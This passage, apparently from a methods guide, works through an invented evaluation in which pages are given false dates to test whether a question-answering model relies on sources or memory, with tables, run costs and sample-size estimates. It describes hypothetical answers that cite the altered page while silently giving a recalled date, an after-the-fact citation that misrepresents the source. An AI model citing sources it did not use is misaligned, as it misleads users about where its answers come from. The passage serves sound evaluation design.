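Suppose a developer has 100 questions like the one about the lighthouse, each with a page that gives the answer. The developer changes the date on each page, uses a frozen replay and checks that no copy of the true date remains. The model gives the altered date in 55 answers, gives the original date in 35 and flags the conflict in 10. These numbers, and the results below, are invented.

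The 55 answers show that the model used the page, because they give a date that appeared nowhere else. They do not show good judgment, since all 55 dates are false. The 10 answers that flag a conflict also show that the model read the page, so the page visibly affected 65 answers in total. If the developer discarded the 10, as *Cited but Unused* would, the share that followed the page would rise from 55% to 61% (55 of 90).

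The 35 answers with the original date suggest reliance on memory, but the developer still needs to examine their citations. Suppose 28 of them cite the altered page for the original date. These are the clearest evidence of after-the-fact citation, and they would all have looked supported if the page had not been altered. The other seven cite nothing, so they may be unchecked, but they do not misrepresent a source.

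The developer also needs to know which dates the model could recall. Suppose it recalls 60 of the 100 in a run without tools.

| | Follows the page | Keeps the original date | Flags the conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recalls the date without tools | 15 | 35 | 10 | 60 |
| Model does not recall it | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The model followed the page in 55% of all cases. In the 60 cases where it already knew the date, it followed the page in only 15 (25%) and kept the date it recalled, without saying so, in 35 (58%). Most of its apparent reliance on sources came from questions where it did not already know the date.

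A full test needs five kinds of run:

| What the model receives | What the run is for |
|---|---|
| No tools | Finding out which dates it can recall |
| The original page | Checking that it reads the page correctly and gives a stable answer |
| The page with a false date | Testing whether the date on the page affects the answer |
| The page with an irrelevant detail changed | Checking that edits do not alter answers for some other reason |
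| The page with the date removed | Testing whether it admits that the page does not give the date |

Answers vary by chance, so the developer might do each run three times, or 1,500 runs in total. Jeffries spent $74.44 on 1,200 agent runs, including grading and pilot tests, or about six cents per run. At that rate, the test would cost about $93. The agents in Sánchez's study had to search through files, and their runs cost an average of 14 cents with only the needed documents and 54 cents with the full folder, so 1,500 runs would cost about $210 or $810.

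People would also have to choose plausible false dates, look for leftover copies of the true ones and review the answers. If this took ten minutes per question, it would add about 17 hours of work. That would cost about $250 at the $15 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid their raters, and more with skilled reviewers.

One hundred questions are enough to reveal a common problem but not to compare similar models. The 95% interval for the 55% result runs from about 45% to 64%. The developer would need nearly 400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that follows the page 55% of the time and one that follows it 65% of the time. That would roughly quadruple the computing bill and the human work for each model.
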